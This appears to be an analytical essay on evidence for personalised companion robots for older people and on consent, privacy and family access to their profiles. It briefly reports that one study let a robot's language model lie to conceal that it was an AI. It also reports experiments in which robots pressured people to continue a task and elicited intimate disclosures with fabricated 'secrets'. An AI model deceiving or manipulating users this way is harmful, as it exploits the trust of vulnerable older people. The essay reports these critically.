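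In the scripted conversation, the robot spoke the next line regardless of what the person said. Each line began with something like "I see" and ended with a question. In another conversation, the language model GPT-3.5 wrote the replies. In the personalised one, the same model also received a profile with the person's gender, age range, education, past jobs, three interests and personality questionnaire scores. The effect of the profile is therefore the difference between the two GPT-3.5 conversations.

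After each conversation, participants rated 25 statements on a five-point scale. The statements came from the Almere model, a questionnaire about how well older people accept social robots, and covered topics including trust, enjoyment, usefulness and willingness to use the robot. The differences between the three conversations were small. The type of conversation seemed to affect younger and older people differently, but no two types differed significantly within either age group. Pozzi and colleagues set a strict significance threshold because, at the usual 5% level, one or two of their 33 comparisons would probably look significant by chance.

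The older participants were about as willing to use a robot that ignored their answers as one that had a profile of their interests, with a median score of 3 out of 5 for all three versions. The language model did use the profile to steer the conversation towards those interests, and it sometimes mentioned the person's background. In interviews afterwards, some people said they had noticed a difference between the scripted and generated conversations, but their ratings didn't reflect it, so the questionnaire may not have been sensitive enough.

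With 18 older people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from profiles. The robot took an average of 13 seconds to reply in the personalised version, which probably left time for only about ten exchanges, and eight of the older participants said its speech was sometimes hard to understand. Trust was already fairly high in every version, perhaps because people who volunteer for a robot study tend to like robots. The experiment also used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old.

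The profile also held less information than supporters have in mind. It came from a form that participants had filled in shortly before, and the robot had no earlier conversations to draw on. It could talk about gardening with someone who had ticked gardening, but it couldn't ask about dizziness she had mentioned a few days earlier.

### Robots that remembered everyone

Other studies have tested robots that remember earlier conversations, but without comparing them with robots that don't. In *What Do Older Adults Want?* (2025), 30 healthy older adults had three one-hour sessions with a robot that recalled their previous conversations. They were very satisfied with its ability to remember them and particularly valued its health monitoring and help with recalling the past. The abstract mentions no comparison group, so their satisfaction may have come as much from three hours of attentive conversation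 as from the robot's memory.

*Designing Social Robots with LLMs for Engaging Human Interaction* (Pinto-Bernal, Biondina and Belpaeme, 2025) describes a test in Belgium of the humanoid robot Pepper with seven people aged 73 to 88, mostly in their own homes. Each person had two conversations of about ten minutes. After the first, a language model summarised what it had learned about the person, and the software gave the model that summary for the second.

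In interviews, participants often named the robot's memory as a key reason the conversations felt human and meaningful. All seven found the robot comforting, and the three who said they were lonely would have enjoyed having it at home. But the researchers had recruited them through informal contacts and stayed in the room during the conversations. None had experience with robots, and Pinto-Bernal and colleagues acknowledge that novelty seemed to increase the participants' enthusiasm.

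Participants could end each conversation whenever they liked, and only in the second could the robot draw on an earlier one. Five of the seven ended the second conversation sooner than the first, and the average length fell from about 11 minutes to just under 10. The drop could be due to chance, given so few people, or to fading novelty. But the evidence in favour of memory comes from interviews, and participants did not choose to talk for longer once the robot remembered them.

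HARMONI's 15-minute user study with 20 older people had two conditions. In one, participants told the system facts to see whether it would remember them. In the other, the researchers had entered the facts beforehand. Both conditions used stored information. According to the paper's abstract, HARMONI outperforms plain language models in user satisfaction, among other things, but participants in the user study did not try a plain language model.

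Malécot and colleagues report that participants were very satisfied with the personalisation and liked being told when the system had no answer. Opinions differed on whether it should congratulate them on their questions. Two specialists in ageing rated the interactions at about 4 out of 5. The usability score of 82.4 is well above the paper's threshold of 72 for acceptable usability. The study did not measure trust. Like the expert ratings of USER-LLM R1's answers, these results show that people thought the output was good, but not that it benefited older people.

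### Usability, engagement, trust and wellbeing

Engagement, trust and wellbeing need separate evidence, because a robot can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | What researchers usually record | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | Ratings of how easy and acceptable the robot is to use | A patient researcher who helps when something goes wrong |
| Engagement | How often and how long people use it | Novelty, frequent prompts, having nobody else to talk to |
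| Trust | Whether people say they would rely on it, or follow its advice | A friendly voice, or not knowing what it does with their data |
| Wellbeing | Loneliness, mood or quality of life before and after | Extra attention from the researchers, a visit from family |

HARMONI's score came from a standard ten-item usability questionnaire. Usability matters because Edith can't benefit from a robot she can't operate, but a robot that is easy to use may still give her bad advice or leave her as lonely as before.

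Engagement is easy to measure because the robot's software logs every interaction. Robotics 24/7 reports that ElliQ's users in New York interacted with it more than 30 times a day, six days a week. Some of those interactions happen because ElliQ is set to start conversations by itself several times a day. The number also doesn't show what the interactions replaced. WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* describes Martha Lipham, who lives in a senior living facility in Elmira. She liked its bingo nights but preferred ElliQ to the other players, so one week she skipped bingo to talk to the robot.

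That evening would look like a success in a usage log. Lipham may well have enjoyed it more than bingo, but if she stopped going to bingo altogether, she could end up more isolated while feeling less lonely. Allison Marziliano, a researcher on loneliness in older adults, told WAMC that giving a very lonely person a non-human companion could harm their social life. To test this, researchers would have to track people's contact with others, as well as their use of the robot, for longer than one evening.

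Trust is harder to measure, and some researchers infer it from engagement. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) says trust can be classified by the frequency, consistency, depth and variety of someone's interactions with the robot. This measure would overestimate the trust of a man who chats to the robot all day because nobody visits him, but who would never believe what it told him about his heart tablets. It would also underestimate the trust of a woman who relies on the robot completely for one daily reminder.

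Pozzi and colleagues asked about trust directly, but after a five-minute chat in which nothing was at stake. A more informative test would be whether people follow a robot's advice when it is right and question it when it is wrong. Higher trust isn't always good. Pinto-Bernal and colleagues instructed Pepper's language model to be warm and empathetic, and allowed it to lie to avoid revealing that it was an AI language model. A profile that makes people trust such a robot more may also make them easier to mislead.

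Wellbeing matters most to Edith, and researchers have well-tested questionnaires for parts of it, such as loneliness and depression. These can show that someone feels better than she did a month ago, but not why.

### The 95% claim from New York

The most widely repeated result about a companion robot is that ElliQ cut loneliness among older New Yorkers by 95%. New York's ageing office and Intuition Robotics announced the result together in 2023, and Greg Olsen, who runs the office, told WAMC that the programme had achieved this reduction. Small (2026) still cited the figure in *‘She Makes Me Laugh’* in February 2026.

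Intuition Robotics' *The Results Are In* (2023) reports that ElliQ reduced loneliness for 95.9% of respondents, and the state has also said that 95% of users find the robot helpful against loneliness. The 95.9% figure more likely describes how many people reported an improvement than how much their loneliness fell. If 100 people score 50 on a loneliness scale, and a month later 95 of them score 49 while the rest still score 50, loneliness has fallen for 95% of them, but the average score has fallen by less than 2%.

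Broadbent and colleagues report that the New York result came from 107 older adults who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days. The state had by then supplied the robot to more than 800 people. The paper mentions no control group. It gives more detail on a larger survey of users from 15 programmes in the United States and Canada, which included some of the 107.

In that survey, 173 of the 278 people approached responded. Of these, 80% said they were less lonely with the robot around, 74% reported a clear improvement in their quality of life, and 56% said the robot helped them connect with other people. The company's 95.9% also comes from a survey that 173 of 278 users completed, but its post doesn't explain why the figure is so much higher. It may include milder answers, since the share reporting a better quality of life rises from 74% to 90% when "somewhat better" is included.

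The 80% who said they felt less lonely is probably too high a figure. ElliQ asked the questions itself, which could make it awkward to complain. The survey excluded anyone who gave up on the robot within the first 30 days, and respondents had used it on more days than non-respondents. About 138 people said they felt less lonely. With the 105 non-respondents included, the share could range from 50% if they had all disagreed to 87% if they had all agreed.

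Dor Skuler, the head of Intuition Robotics, is one of the paper's authors. Elizabeth Broadbent, the lead author, said in an interview that the company had mainly run the study and that a randomised controlled trial should come next. Demaitre (2024), who includes the interview in *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship*, says that the study had randomised controls, but the paper describes none and calls for randomised trials.

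Baycrest, a Canadian care centre for older people, registered one such trial, which studied ElliQ's effects on loneliness, mood and quality of life in people living alone. According to Veeva, a trial database, the trial randomly assigned people to receive the robot or join a waiting list. MedPath, another database, lists the trial as completed, but its results do not seem to have been published.

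ElliQ may still help. Many of its users clearly like it, and it would be impressive if the robot really had made half of the people approached less lonely. But the survey can't show how much of any such change came from the robot. It also can't isolate the effect of the profile, because every user's ElliQ builds one. Irfan and colleagues note that it is unclear how ElliQ learns from its users, because the software is proprietary and changes every three or four weeks. The respondents had been registered for over nine months on average, so a typical user would have had about ten versions.

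Someone like Edith might not have received an ElliQ in New York, because local officials screened out people with conditions that limit cognitive functioning, including Alzheimer's and other forms of dementia.

### What the randomised trials compared

Better evidence that a talking robot can reduce loneliness comes from Japan. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, recruited 73 people aged 65 or over who lived alone in or near Tokyo and felt lonely. They randomly assigned each person to live with BOCCO emo, a small humanoid robot, for four weeks or to go without. The 68 who finished the study had an average age of 82, and 64 were women.

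Everyone filled in a loneliness questionnaire at the start and end, with possible scores from 20 to 80. Scores fell by 3.7 points with the robot and by 0.6 without it. Subtracting one change from the other removes whatever would have happened anyway:

$$\text{effect} = (-3.7) - (-0.6) = -3.1$$

The estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.9 to −0.4. Psychological wellbeing also improved by 1.9 points more in the robot group, on a scale from 0 to 25, but symptoms of depression did not differ significantly. Both groups had about 37 contacts a month with friends, neighbours and relatives before the trial and at the end. This slightly eases the concern that robots will replace visits, although four weeks is too short for families to change their habits much.

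But trained operators, working in shifts around the clock, received each voice message and wrote the reply that BOCCO emo spoke. Murayama and Takase expect the results to apply to other social robots, because people describe similar experiences with fully automated ones, but also report that participants found the conversations more authentic because a human had written the replies. The trial may therefore show mainly that lonely people benefit when a person answers them at any hour.

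The results also call for caution because the security company SECOM, which provided the service with a partner, paid for the research, and its staff handed out the questionnaires. Participants also knew whether they had a robot. *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* later pooled the before-and-after scores of 67 people, including those who received the robot after the control period. That analysis can suggest who improves most, but it has no comparison group without a robot.

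The Japanese trial also didn't vary how much the operators knew about each person. One 83-year-old participant said that hearing her first name made her feel younger, but the robot would need only her name to do that.

Some robots appear to reduce loneliness with no profile at all, so supporters of detailed profiles can't assume that a robot has to know someone well to make them less lonely. When Murayama and Takase planned their trial, they used an earlier one of Paro, a robot seal that cannot hold a conversation. People with Paro ended up with loneliness scores 7 points lower than people without it, more than twice the effect of BOCCO emo on the same scale. The participants in the Paro trial lived in care homes or were in hospital, so the two results are not directly comparable.

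Pooling the studies doesn't give a clear answer either. Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, reviewed 17 studies of robots, chatbots and voice assistants used by older people without cognitive impairment. On average, both loneliness and depression improved to a small or moderate degree. The researchers expressed each improvement as a standardised change:

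$$\text{standardised change} = \frac{\text{average improvement}}{\text{standard deviation of the changes}}$$

The average improvement in loneliness was 0.35, or about a third of the typical spread in how much people changed. The figure was 0.48 for robots and 0.27 for systems without a robot body, but only four of the loneliness studies involved robots. Too few studies had usable control groups, so the review compared people only with themselves before they used the system. This is a problem because loneliness can fall without a robot, as it did slightly among people who had none in the Japanese trial. None of the 17 studies used assessors who were unaware of which treatment people had received. Only one of the studies used a large language model.

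*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* included only randomised trials, eight in all, with 611 participants. Three measured loneliness, with 95 people in the treatment groups and 95 in the control groups. The average difference favoured the treatment by 0.67 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from a benefit of 2.57 to a harm of 1.23, so the result doesn't show whether the agents reduce loneliness.

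More recent studies also have mixed results. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, half of whom had an AI care robot. Their loneliness, social isolation and depression improved significantly compared with the other half. In a study of Hyodol users, loneliness and depression fell in some groups, but not significantly. A pilot with LOVOT, another companion robot, reported less loneliness among 15 people but had no control group.

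### When the novelty wears off

Profiles might matter more after several months, when the robot is no longer a novelty. *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 studies in which people used robots in their own homes or supported flats. The studies lasted from two days to four years, and five were randomised trials. Nearly all focused on people aged 50 or over.

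People often found a robot engaging at first, then lost interest as they learned what it could do, and used it less. This makes short studies hard to interpret. A five-minute conversation measures a first impression, and even a four-week trial may end before interest fades. High ratings in week one could come from novelty, the profile or both.

Supporters can reasonably argue that a profile relieves boredom, because a robot that learns about its user has new things to talk about. The review provides some evidence for this. A robot's ability to learn and adapt encouraged people to use it in seven studies, and personalised content did so in five. Broadbent told Demaitre in an interview that participants in many earlier studies had complained that conversations weren't personalised enough.

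But novelty doesn't have to come from personal data. Some users in the reviewed studies wanted the robot to behave in more varied ways, and surprising or accidental behaviour also kept people interested. For Edith, the robot could play new songs, offer different quizzes or read today's news without keeping a record of her past conversations.

Karaosmanoglu and colleagues found many more reports of robots that worked badly. In 23 of the 39 studies, problems such as misheard speech, lost connections and faulty hardware discouraged people from using the robot. These problems also undermined trust. The numbers don't measure how much each problem mattered, and researchers may have been more likely to notice a robot breaking down than one failing to adapt. Even so, a developer with limited money might help Edith more by improving the microphone than by extending her profile.

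A profile also introduces new errors, such as remarks saved under the wrong person's name, so long-term studies should record the robot's wrong memories as well as its correct ones.

### Separating the profile from the robot

A fair test would need at least three groups of similar people, assigned at random. One group would have a robot that remembers them, another would have the same robot with its memory switched off between conversations, and the third would have no robot. If $Y$ is the average change in loneliness in each group, the total effect splits into two parts:

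$$Y_{\text{remembers}} - Y_{\text{none}} = \underbrace{(Y_{\text{remembers}} - Y_{\text{forgets}})}_{\text{effect of the profile}} + \underbrace{(Y_{\text{forgets}} - Y_{\text{none}})}_{\text{effect of the robot}}$$

The Japanese trial measured only the total effect of a robot with human operators. The TIAGo experiment measured the profile's effect on people's opinions, but not on their loneliness.

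The trial would need one more group to settle the dispute between supporters of detailed profiles and supporters of data minimisation. The robots in this group would have only a short list of facts that a relative or care worker had typed in.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| No robot and a forgetful robot | What a talking robot adds |
| A forgetful robot and one with a short list | What a few basic facts add |
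| A robot with a short list and one with a full profile | What storing conversations and inferences adds |

The comparison between a short list and a full profile matters most for privacy, because it tests whether the stored conversations are worth keeping.

All the robots would have to use the same language model and voice, and respond equally fast. Otherwise a robot that searches a large memory before it speaks might get worse ratings for being slow. The people who assess the results should not know which version each participant had, and the robot should not collect participants' answers about itself. The trial should last at least several months, so that the robots have something to remember and the novelty has time to fade.

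Such a trial would have to be large. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference researchers hope to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's results vary. Murayama and Takase planned for a difference of 7 points and a standard deviation of 10, which gives about 33 people per group, or 36 after allowing for dropouts. In the trial itself, changes in loneliness had a standard deviation of about 5.6. If a profile accounted for half of a 3.1-point effect, a trial would need roughly 200 people per group to detect its contribution. A trial with three groups would need about 600 people, nearly as many as took part in all eight pooled randomised trials combined.

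Researchers could use fewer participants by giving everyone both versions of the robot in random order, as Pozzi and colleagues did. That works for five-minute conversations with an unfamiliar robot. But after three months with a robot that remembers her, Edith might be upset when it no longer does, and her distress would make the version without memory look worse than it would to someone who had never used the other.

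The right measure also depends on what the profile is used for, so loneliness will not always be suitable. If the robot stores Edith's routine to remind her about her tablets, researchers should count missed doses. If it stores her health history to detect problems early, they should count the real problems it finds and the false alarms it raises. A profile could pass one of these tests and fail another, which would justify keeping some of the data and deleting the rest.

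Finally, the trial would have to include people with memory loss. The Japanese trial excluded people with cognitive impairments, and the 30 participants in *What Do Older Adults Want?* were healthy. Edith might gain more than they did from a robot that remembers what she has forgotten, or she might not notice that it remembers anything. To find out, researchers would need people like her to let a robot record them for months.

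## Whether older people can give meaningful consent

A trial that recorded Edith for months would need her consent, and the care home may also ask for it before its own robot keeps a profile of her. Informed consent requires that she understand what she is agreeing to, have the capacity to decide, and be free to refuse and able to withdraw. Each of these conditions is harder to meet when the robot keeps learning about her.

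*Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) explains that informed consent is a special standard from medicine and research, where most people can't understand the risks without an expert's help. The expert therefore has to explain them in good faith and in plain terms. Someone buying a product usually gets weaker protection, because contract law mostly leaves buyers to find out for themselves what they are agreeing to. If Edith joined a university study of the robot, a researcher would have to make sure she understood it, but Anna could order the same robot online and accept the terms without reading them.

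### What Edith would need to know

*Bringing older people's perspectives on consumer socially assistive robots* (Slane and Pedersen, 2025) draws on two qualitative studies of older people's views on privacy and these robots. It describes the robots as hybrids of health monitors, digital assistants and security devices. Someone who wants a robot for company may therefore not realise that it also monitors her health. Citing this work, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues summarise older adults' concerns as three questions: what the robot records, who will see it, and how to stop it.

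A company can tell people what its robot's sensors record, but not everything its software might later infer from the data. Few people who let a doll count how often they pat it would guess that a model might use the count to estimate their risk of depression. In *Let's make up a story*, Hsu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) had 16 older people at a memory-care facility invent stories with a robot that a person controlled. The researchers suggest that a future robot could use what people reveal in such stories to recommend activities, routines and social contacts. Some people might like that, but agreeing to make up a story about a photograph doesn't mean agreeing to have the story used this way.

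Consenting to a robot's profile of its user differs from consenting to an operation, although companies could reply that patients don't know exactly how an operation will turn out either. A surgeon can name the main risks beforehand, and the operation ends, whereas every software update can give the profile a new use.

People can also be told something without understanding it. Berzuk and colleagues give the example of a patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" without realising that the surgeon will take out a whole organ. A promise to "personalise your experience" could mislead Edith in the same way.

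For *Development of an ethical framework for the use of social robots*, Ware, Rigaud and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 health professionals in and around Paris who had used robots such as Paro and the humanoid NAO with older people. The interviews took place in the first half of 2022. All the professionals agreed that staff should explain openly what a robot is. But many patients believed that NAO was acting by itself when a member of staff was controlling it from a computer. Some professionals worried that too much explanation would spoil the experience.

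That worry applies more to reminding people that the robot is a machine than to telling them what happens to their data. Staff can tell Edith that the robot remembers what she says, and that the nurses can read it, without repeatedly reminding her that it is only a machine.

### Free robots and the freedom to refuse

Many ElliQ users get the robot free from an ageing agency or through Medicaid. Nobody is forced to accept, and the offer may bring a companion to someone who could never have paid for one. But users must accept the terms as they stand or go without, an arrangement lawyers call a contract of adhesion. Developers described similar all-or-nothing products to Mannheim and colleagues. Someone who sees nobody for most of the week might agree to almost any terms. Berzuk and colleagues note that courts have struck down some contracts of this kind but tend not to interfere with bad ones.

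Meaningful consent is harder to obtain when an insurer pays for the robot. Berridge, Demiris and Kaye (2021), in *Domain Experts on Dementia-Care Technologies*, surveyed 21 American and Canadian specialists in ageing and technology. Some feared that recordings could reveal risky activities or a failure to follow medical advice, and so lead to higher premiums or refused cover. This was a prediction rather than a report of actual cases. Users who don't know about this risk have not given informed consent, and those who do know have a reason to hide things from the robot. An agency could reduce the pressure on users by offering the same robot free with its long-term memory switched off, and by promising that refusing will not affect any other service.

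In a care home, the pressure to consent may come from the paperwork. A psychologist told Ware and colleagues that, on admission, residents or their relatives give general consent to all the institution's activities. It is hard to think carefully about voiceprints while moving in, and the form may then cover a robot that arrives two years later.

The robot can also make it harder to say no. Berzuk and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot pressed people to continue a dull task. Nearly half carried on, although they all knew they could stop at any time, and many participants thought the robot was broken or mistaken. Another robot persuaded people to reveal intimate information by first telling them "secrets" of its own. Berzuk and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often stage such experiments to exaggerate the effect. The experiments are still a good reason to have a person,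 not the robot, ask Edith whether the robot may keep a profile of her at all.

### Withdrawing after a year

Someone who leaves a study usually loses little. But if Edith has the robot's profile of her deleted after a year, the robot will no longer have a record of who she is or what music she likes. She keeps the right to withdraw, but she loses more by withdrawing as the profile becomes more useful.

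Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues regard the right to refuse, pause or mute a device as a form of privacy. They recommend cautious default settings and choices that people can see and reverse. A developer could follow this advice by separating the robot's functions, so that Edith could delete her conversations and keep her reminders. But if Anna has already read a note about her mother's health, she will still know what it said after Edith deletes the robot's copy.

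To withdraw, Edith also has to remember that she consented. One geriatrician in Ware and colleagues' study said that consent means understanding the situation, weighing the alternatives, making a choice and maintaining it over time. Edith might manage the first three on Monday morning but forget all of it by Wednesday.

### When someone else signs

A diagnosis of dementia doesn't necessarily mean that Edith can't consent, because capacity depends on the decision and the time of day. If she can't make this choice even when she is alert, a proxy such as Anna may sign for her, but Edith's wishes still matter. In Green and colleagues' survey, people with dementia and their family carers stressed the importance of consent, even though they were broadly willing to let robots track people's movements.

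In *Use of a Social Robot (LOVOT) for Persons With Dementia*, Dinesen, Hansen and colleagues (2022) tested LOVOT, a small wheeled robot that responds to touch, with 42 residents of three Danish nursing homes. Some residents signed the consent form themselves, but for most, a spouse, son or daughter signed as guardian. This is surprising because the study was meant for people with mild dementia. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers decided who was able to sign.

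The regional ethics committee told the researchers that they didn't need its approval because LOVOT was neither a new treatment nor a medical device. The researchers still followed the Declaration of Helsinki, the international principles for medical research on people. They held information meetings for residents, relatives and staff, and excluded anyone who refused. Consent in this study was stricter than agreeing to a shop's terms and conditions, partly because the researchers chose to make it stricter.

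The researchers also kept LOVOT offline to comply with European data protection law and keep data off its maker's server in Japan. LOVOT can photograph and recognise faces, so this precaution mattered. It also made the guardians' decision easier, because they were agreeing to two sessions a week for up to 12 weeks without also having to let a company store the older person's conversations for years.

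A guardian's signature can't show whether a resident wants the robot on a particular afternoon. Most of the Danish residents accepted LOVOT, but staff took one man away because he reacted violently after being with it. Someone therefore has to keep watching for assent and for **dissent**, meaning any sign that the person doesn't want to continue.

The professionals in Ware and colleagues' study watched for people turning away, grimacing or shouting, but they did not all set the same threshold for refusal. One geriatrician said that even "a slight disagreement" counts as a refusal. An activity leader thought there might be something to build on "if they don't start screaming, crying, or trying to leave". If Edith only frowned and looked out of the window, the geriatrician would probably stop the session, but the activity leader might continue.

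Staff also offered the robot again after a refusal, and stopped if the person kept refusing. This can be reasonable, since moods change. One activity leader remembered people who walked out, offended by the whole idea, but later came back to see what the group was doing. But a tired resident may give in to repeated offers just to be left alone. A care home could agree in advance how often staff may ask.

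All these signs concern only the session. When Edith pulls her chair closer, she shows that she is enjoying her time with the robot, but not whether a company may keep her voiceprint. By giving or withholding assent, she can decide whether the robot stays in the room, but someone else has to decide what it may store. The less Edith understands about storage, the stronger the case for storing very little.

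Requiring a signature can also keep people out of research. In *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health*, Hung, Zhao and colleagues (2025) draw on their studies of Paro and LOVOT in Canadian care homes and describe Mr Lee, who had advanced dementia and no family or close contacts to sign for him. Ordinary research rules would exclude him, although someone so isolated might benefit a great deal from a companion robot.

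Hung and colleagues recommend that staff who know such residents well interpret their reactions and keep checking them throughout the study. In their example, a care aide noticed that a resident smiled and leaned forward when others were with the robot, and argued for including him. A mistake would do little harm with a cuddly robot that stores little data, but more with one that records conversations, because staff would be approving a permanent record on the basis of such reactions.

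Staff can misread people, too. In one of the homes, they invited only English speakers to sessions with Paro and assumed that Mrs Zhang, an 85-year-old Mandarin speaker, would not benefit. When a researcher invited her to pet the seal, she hugged it and told it about her white cat.

### Everyone else in the lounge

If Edith has agreed to face recognition and George has not, the robot still has to scan George's face to check whether he has consented. The same goes for every care worker and visitor who walks past.

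If the robot then deletes George's embedding, it has to scan him again the next time he looks up. If it keeps the embedding to recognise him as someone who refused, it stores his biometric data without his consent. Immediate deletion is clearly better because it limits the intrusion, but George still hasn't consented to the scans.

The home could ask everyone beforehand. If each of the lounge's eleven residents had a 90% chance of agreeing, and they decided independently, the chance that all of them would agree is

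$$0.9^{11} \approx 0.31$$

So about two times in three, at least one resident would object, before anyone had asked the visitors and staff. A majority vote would be easier to win, but it would override George. Care workers may not feel free to refuse. None of the professionals in Ware and colleagues' study had any say in choosing the robot they worked with.

A better solution is to avoid scanning the whole room. Edith could start a conversation by pressing a button or holding up a badge, with face recognition switched off. The robot could also stay in her room, where she has fewer visitors and a notice on the door can warn them. Its microphone would still pick up anyone sitting next to her.

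For the study *Not in the Café*, LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues asked 37 residents of an American independent living facility, aged 70 to 94, to discuss AI companions in early 2025. Some also tried two voice assistants in a group and discussed drawings of what such devices might do after long use. One resident said, "I don't think that contraption should be here, not in the café".

These residents worried mainly about what a device might say in front of others. In one drawing, a woman is eating cake with her son when her AI companion reminds her that she is pre-diabetic. Most participants rejected such disclosures. George's presence is therefore a risk to Edith's privacy as well as his own. In her room, she might happily tell the robot about her dizziness, but she might be mortified if it asked about it in the lounge.

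### What Anna supplies and what she reads

Anna typed part of her mother Edith's profile, which also includes information about Anna. Edith talks to the robot about Anna's marriage, job and operation last year. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that relatives dislike giving a robot family information partly because they lose control over who else receives it. Edith can consent to the robot keeping her own memories, but her consent doesn't cover Anna's medical history.

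Anna may also want to read the profile. LaRubbio and colleagues showed residents a drawing of a companion that tells a woman, in front of visiting relatives, that she hasn't been to a community event for over a week. One resident said, "It's sort of tattling on you". She added that residents hadn't moved there to report to their families.

A participant in *Development and User-Centered Evaluation of Smart Systems for Loneliness Monitoring* said, "I might not want my daughter to know how I'm feeling". The participant hesitated when an interviewer asked whether they would want to see their own mother's data. The same person can want both privacy from their children and information about their parents.

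Some participants in that study preferred to set conditions on when others would be told. One would want others to know after three weeks alone and a breakdown at home, but not every time they felt a bit off and skipped the coffee shop. With a rule like this, Anna would find out when her mother needs her without getting a daily report.

Too much secrecy can also be dangerous. In *Rules for Robots* (Xi and Oehlberg, 2026), six people aged 71 to 82 helped design privacy rules for a social robot. One of them, Karen, made up a story about a woman called June who collapses at home. June has told her robot not to reveal her medicines to anyone, so it doesn't tell the emergency responders about them. After leaving hospital, June talks to her children about the rule and then changes it.

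Such a discussion works if the children mean well. Xi and Oehlberg cite an estimate that up to 10% of older Canadians experience abuse, including financial and psychological abuse. A care home should therefore treat signing for a resident and reading her file as separate powers. Anna may need to sign for the resident, but that should not automatically let her read the file.

### After Edith dies

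Owners of companion robots can withdraw their consent only while they are alive. *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) describes research at the University of Manitoba into what should happen to these robots, and the private information they store, when their owners die. Clara Xie, the PhD student running the study with older participants, told Sweatman, "We don't know the answers."

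Anna might treasure a recording of her mother talking about the dance bands. She might also find remarks that Edith made to the robot because Anna wasn't there. A woman in one of Irfan and colleagues' workshops said it would be very strange to tell a robot about your whole life and then have someone else get access to it. The profile could also contain George's secrets, and he may still be alive.

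A sensible default would be to delete everything unless Edith had chosen otherwise while she had the capacity. She could leave Anna the songs and childhood stories but not the health notes. If there were questions about how Edith died, the home might need to keep a few records for longer, such as records of missed tablets, but that would not be a reason to keep her conversations.

### Choosing item by item

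Many of these problems arise because one signature covers everything. The main proposed solution is to let people choose which information goes to whom, and to ask them again as circumstances change. The homebound older adults in *Voice Assistants for Mental Health Services* saw benefits in sharing data about their mental health and activities with their caregivers, but wanted the assistant to ask each time because their wishes could change from one day or activity to the next.

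Xi and Oehlberg's participants worked out what such a system might look like. The researchers introduced them to contextual integrity, the theory that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways people consider appropriate. The theory describes each flow by five things: who the information is about, who shares it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the conditions for sharing it. For example, "The robot may tell the nurse about Edith's dizziness if Edith agrees" specifies all five.

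One participant, Don, wanted a grid showing types of information and the people allowed to see them. Several participants preferred to start with strict limits, and Don suggested relaxing them as trust grew. He also wanted a log of what the robot had revealed, to whom and when. Participants disagreed about whether a robot should work out privacy rules by itself, but those open to it still wanted to approve each rule first. Don also wanted to review the robot's conclusions about him regularly, perhaps once a week.

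Edith's grid might look like this:

| Information | Care staff | Anna | The company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite songs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Missed tablets | Yes | After two days | No |
| Dizziness or pain | Ask each time | Ask each time | No |
| Low mood | Ask each time | If it lasts a week | No |
| What she says about other people | No | No | No |

A complete grid would be much longer. With the 41 types of data on Mannheim and colleagues' list and five possible recipients, Edith would have to make 205 decisions. Grouping the data into nine categories would reduce these to 45, but would obscure important differences. Don pointed out that he would want the robot to call for help if he had a heart attack, but might not want it to discuss his medication.

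A robot may also fail to recognise a private topic in ordinary speech. Karen worried that a robot told to keep quiet about "inheritance" might not realise that the rule covers a remark about leaving someone money. Another participant, John, thought that no one could check all the rules in advance, and that a mistake might go unnoticed for years.

These six people also had a great deal of help. Each attended five sessions, about nine hours in all, and Don said someone new to the subject would find it "too much of a blank slate". He and others suggested robots come with default rules. None of the six seemed to have a cognitive impairment, and Karen said her mother, whose illness had affected her brain, could not have done any of it. Karen and her husband proposed that someone with power of attorney take over in such cases. Another participant wanted a second person to witness important changes.

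### Asking Edith about one remark

A spoken version could spare Edith the grid. Suppose she is alone with the robot in her room and says her tablets make her dizzy. The robot asks, "Shall I tell the nurse?" Edith says yes. "Shall I remember it until you see the doctor on Thursday?" She supposes so. "May I tell Anna?" "No," says Edith, "she'd only fuss." The robot replies, "I'll tell the nurse, remember it until Thursday and not tell Anna. If you change your mind, say 'forget it'."

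Asking Edith this way is better than giving her a form on moving day, because she knows what the information is, who will get it and when the robot will delete it. She can refuse one part without losing the rest, and each question is simple enough that she may have the capacity to answer it even if she couldn't follow a privacy policy.

The first difficulty is fatigue. The robot asked Edith three questions about one remark. At that rate, twenty remarks in an afternoon would lead to sixty questions, and she might soon say yes just to make them stop. The robot should therefore ask only before keeping something or passing it on, and treat silence or "I suppose so" as a no. Under that rule it would not have remembered the dizziness until Thursday, though the nurse would still know. Default rules could cover routine matters such as songs.

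Forgetting is harder to solve. By Wednesday, Edith may have forgotten telling the robot anything. It could remind her in private, ask whether she still agrees, and delete the note if she is surprised or upset. But she might say yes on Tuesday, no on Wednesday and yes again on Thursday, with equal conviction each time. Following her latest answer respects what she wants at that moment, but the robot could then delete a note she would want the doctor to see. For a health complaint, the robot can avoid the problem by sending the nurse a single message and keeping no note.

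**Family pressure** may not be audible. If Anna sits beside Edith and says, "Tell it yes, Mum", Edith may agree to keep the peace. The robot could save questions about Anna until Anna has left, and a care worker could check the answers from time to time. Even then, Edith may say yes because she depends on Anna and doesn't want to hurt her. Anna may also be right that she needs to know. If Anna is Edith's legal proxy, someone has to decide which questions Anna may answer for her mother and which Edith can still answer herself.

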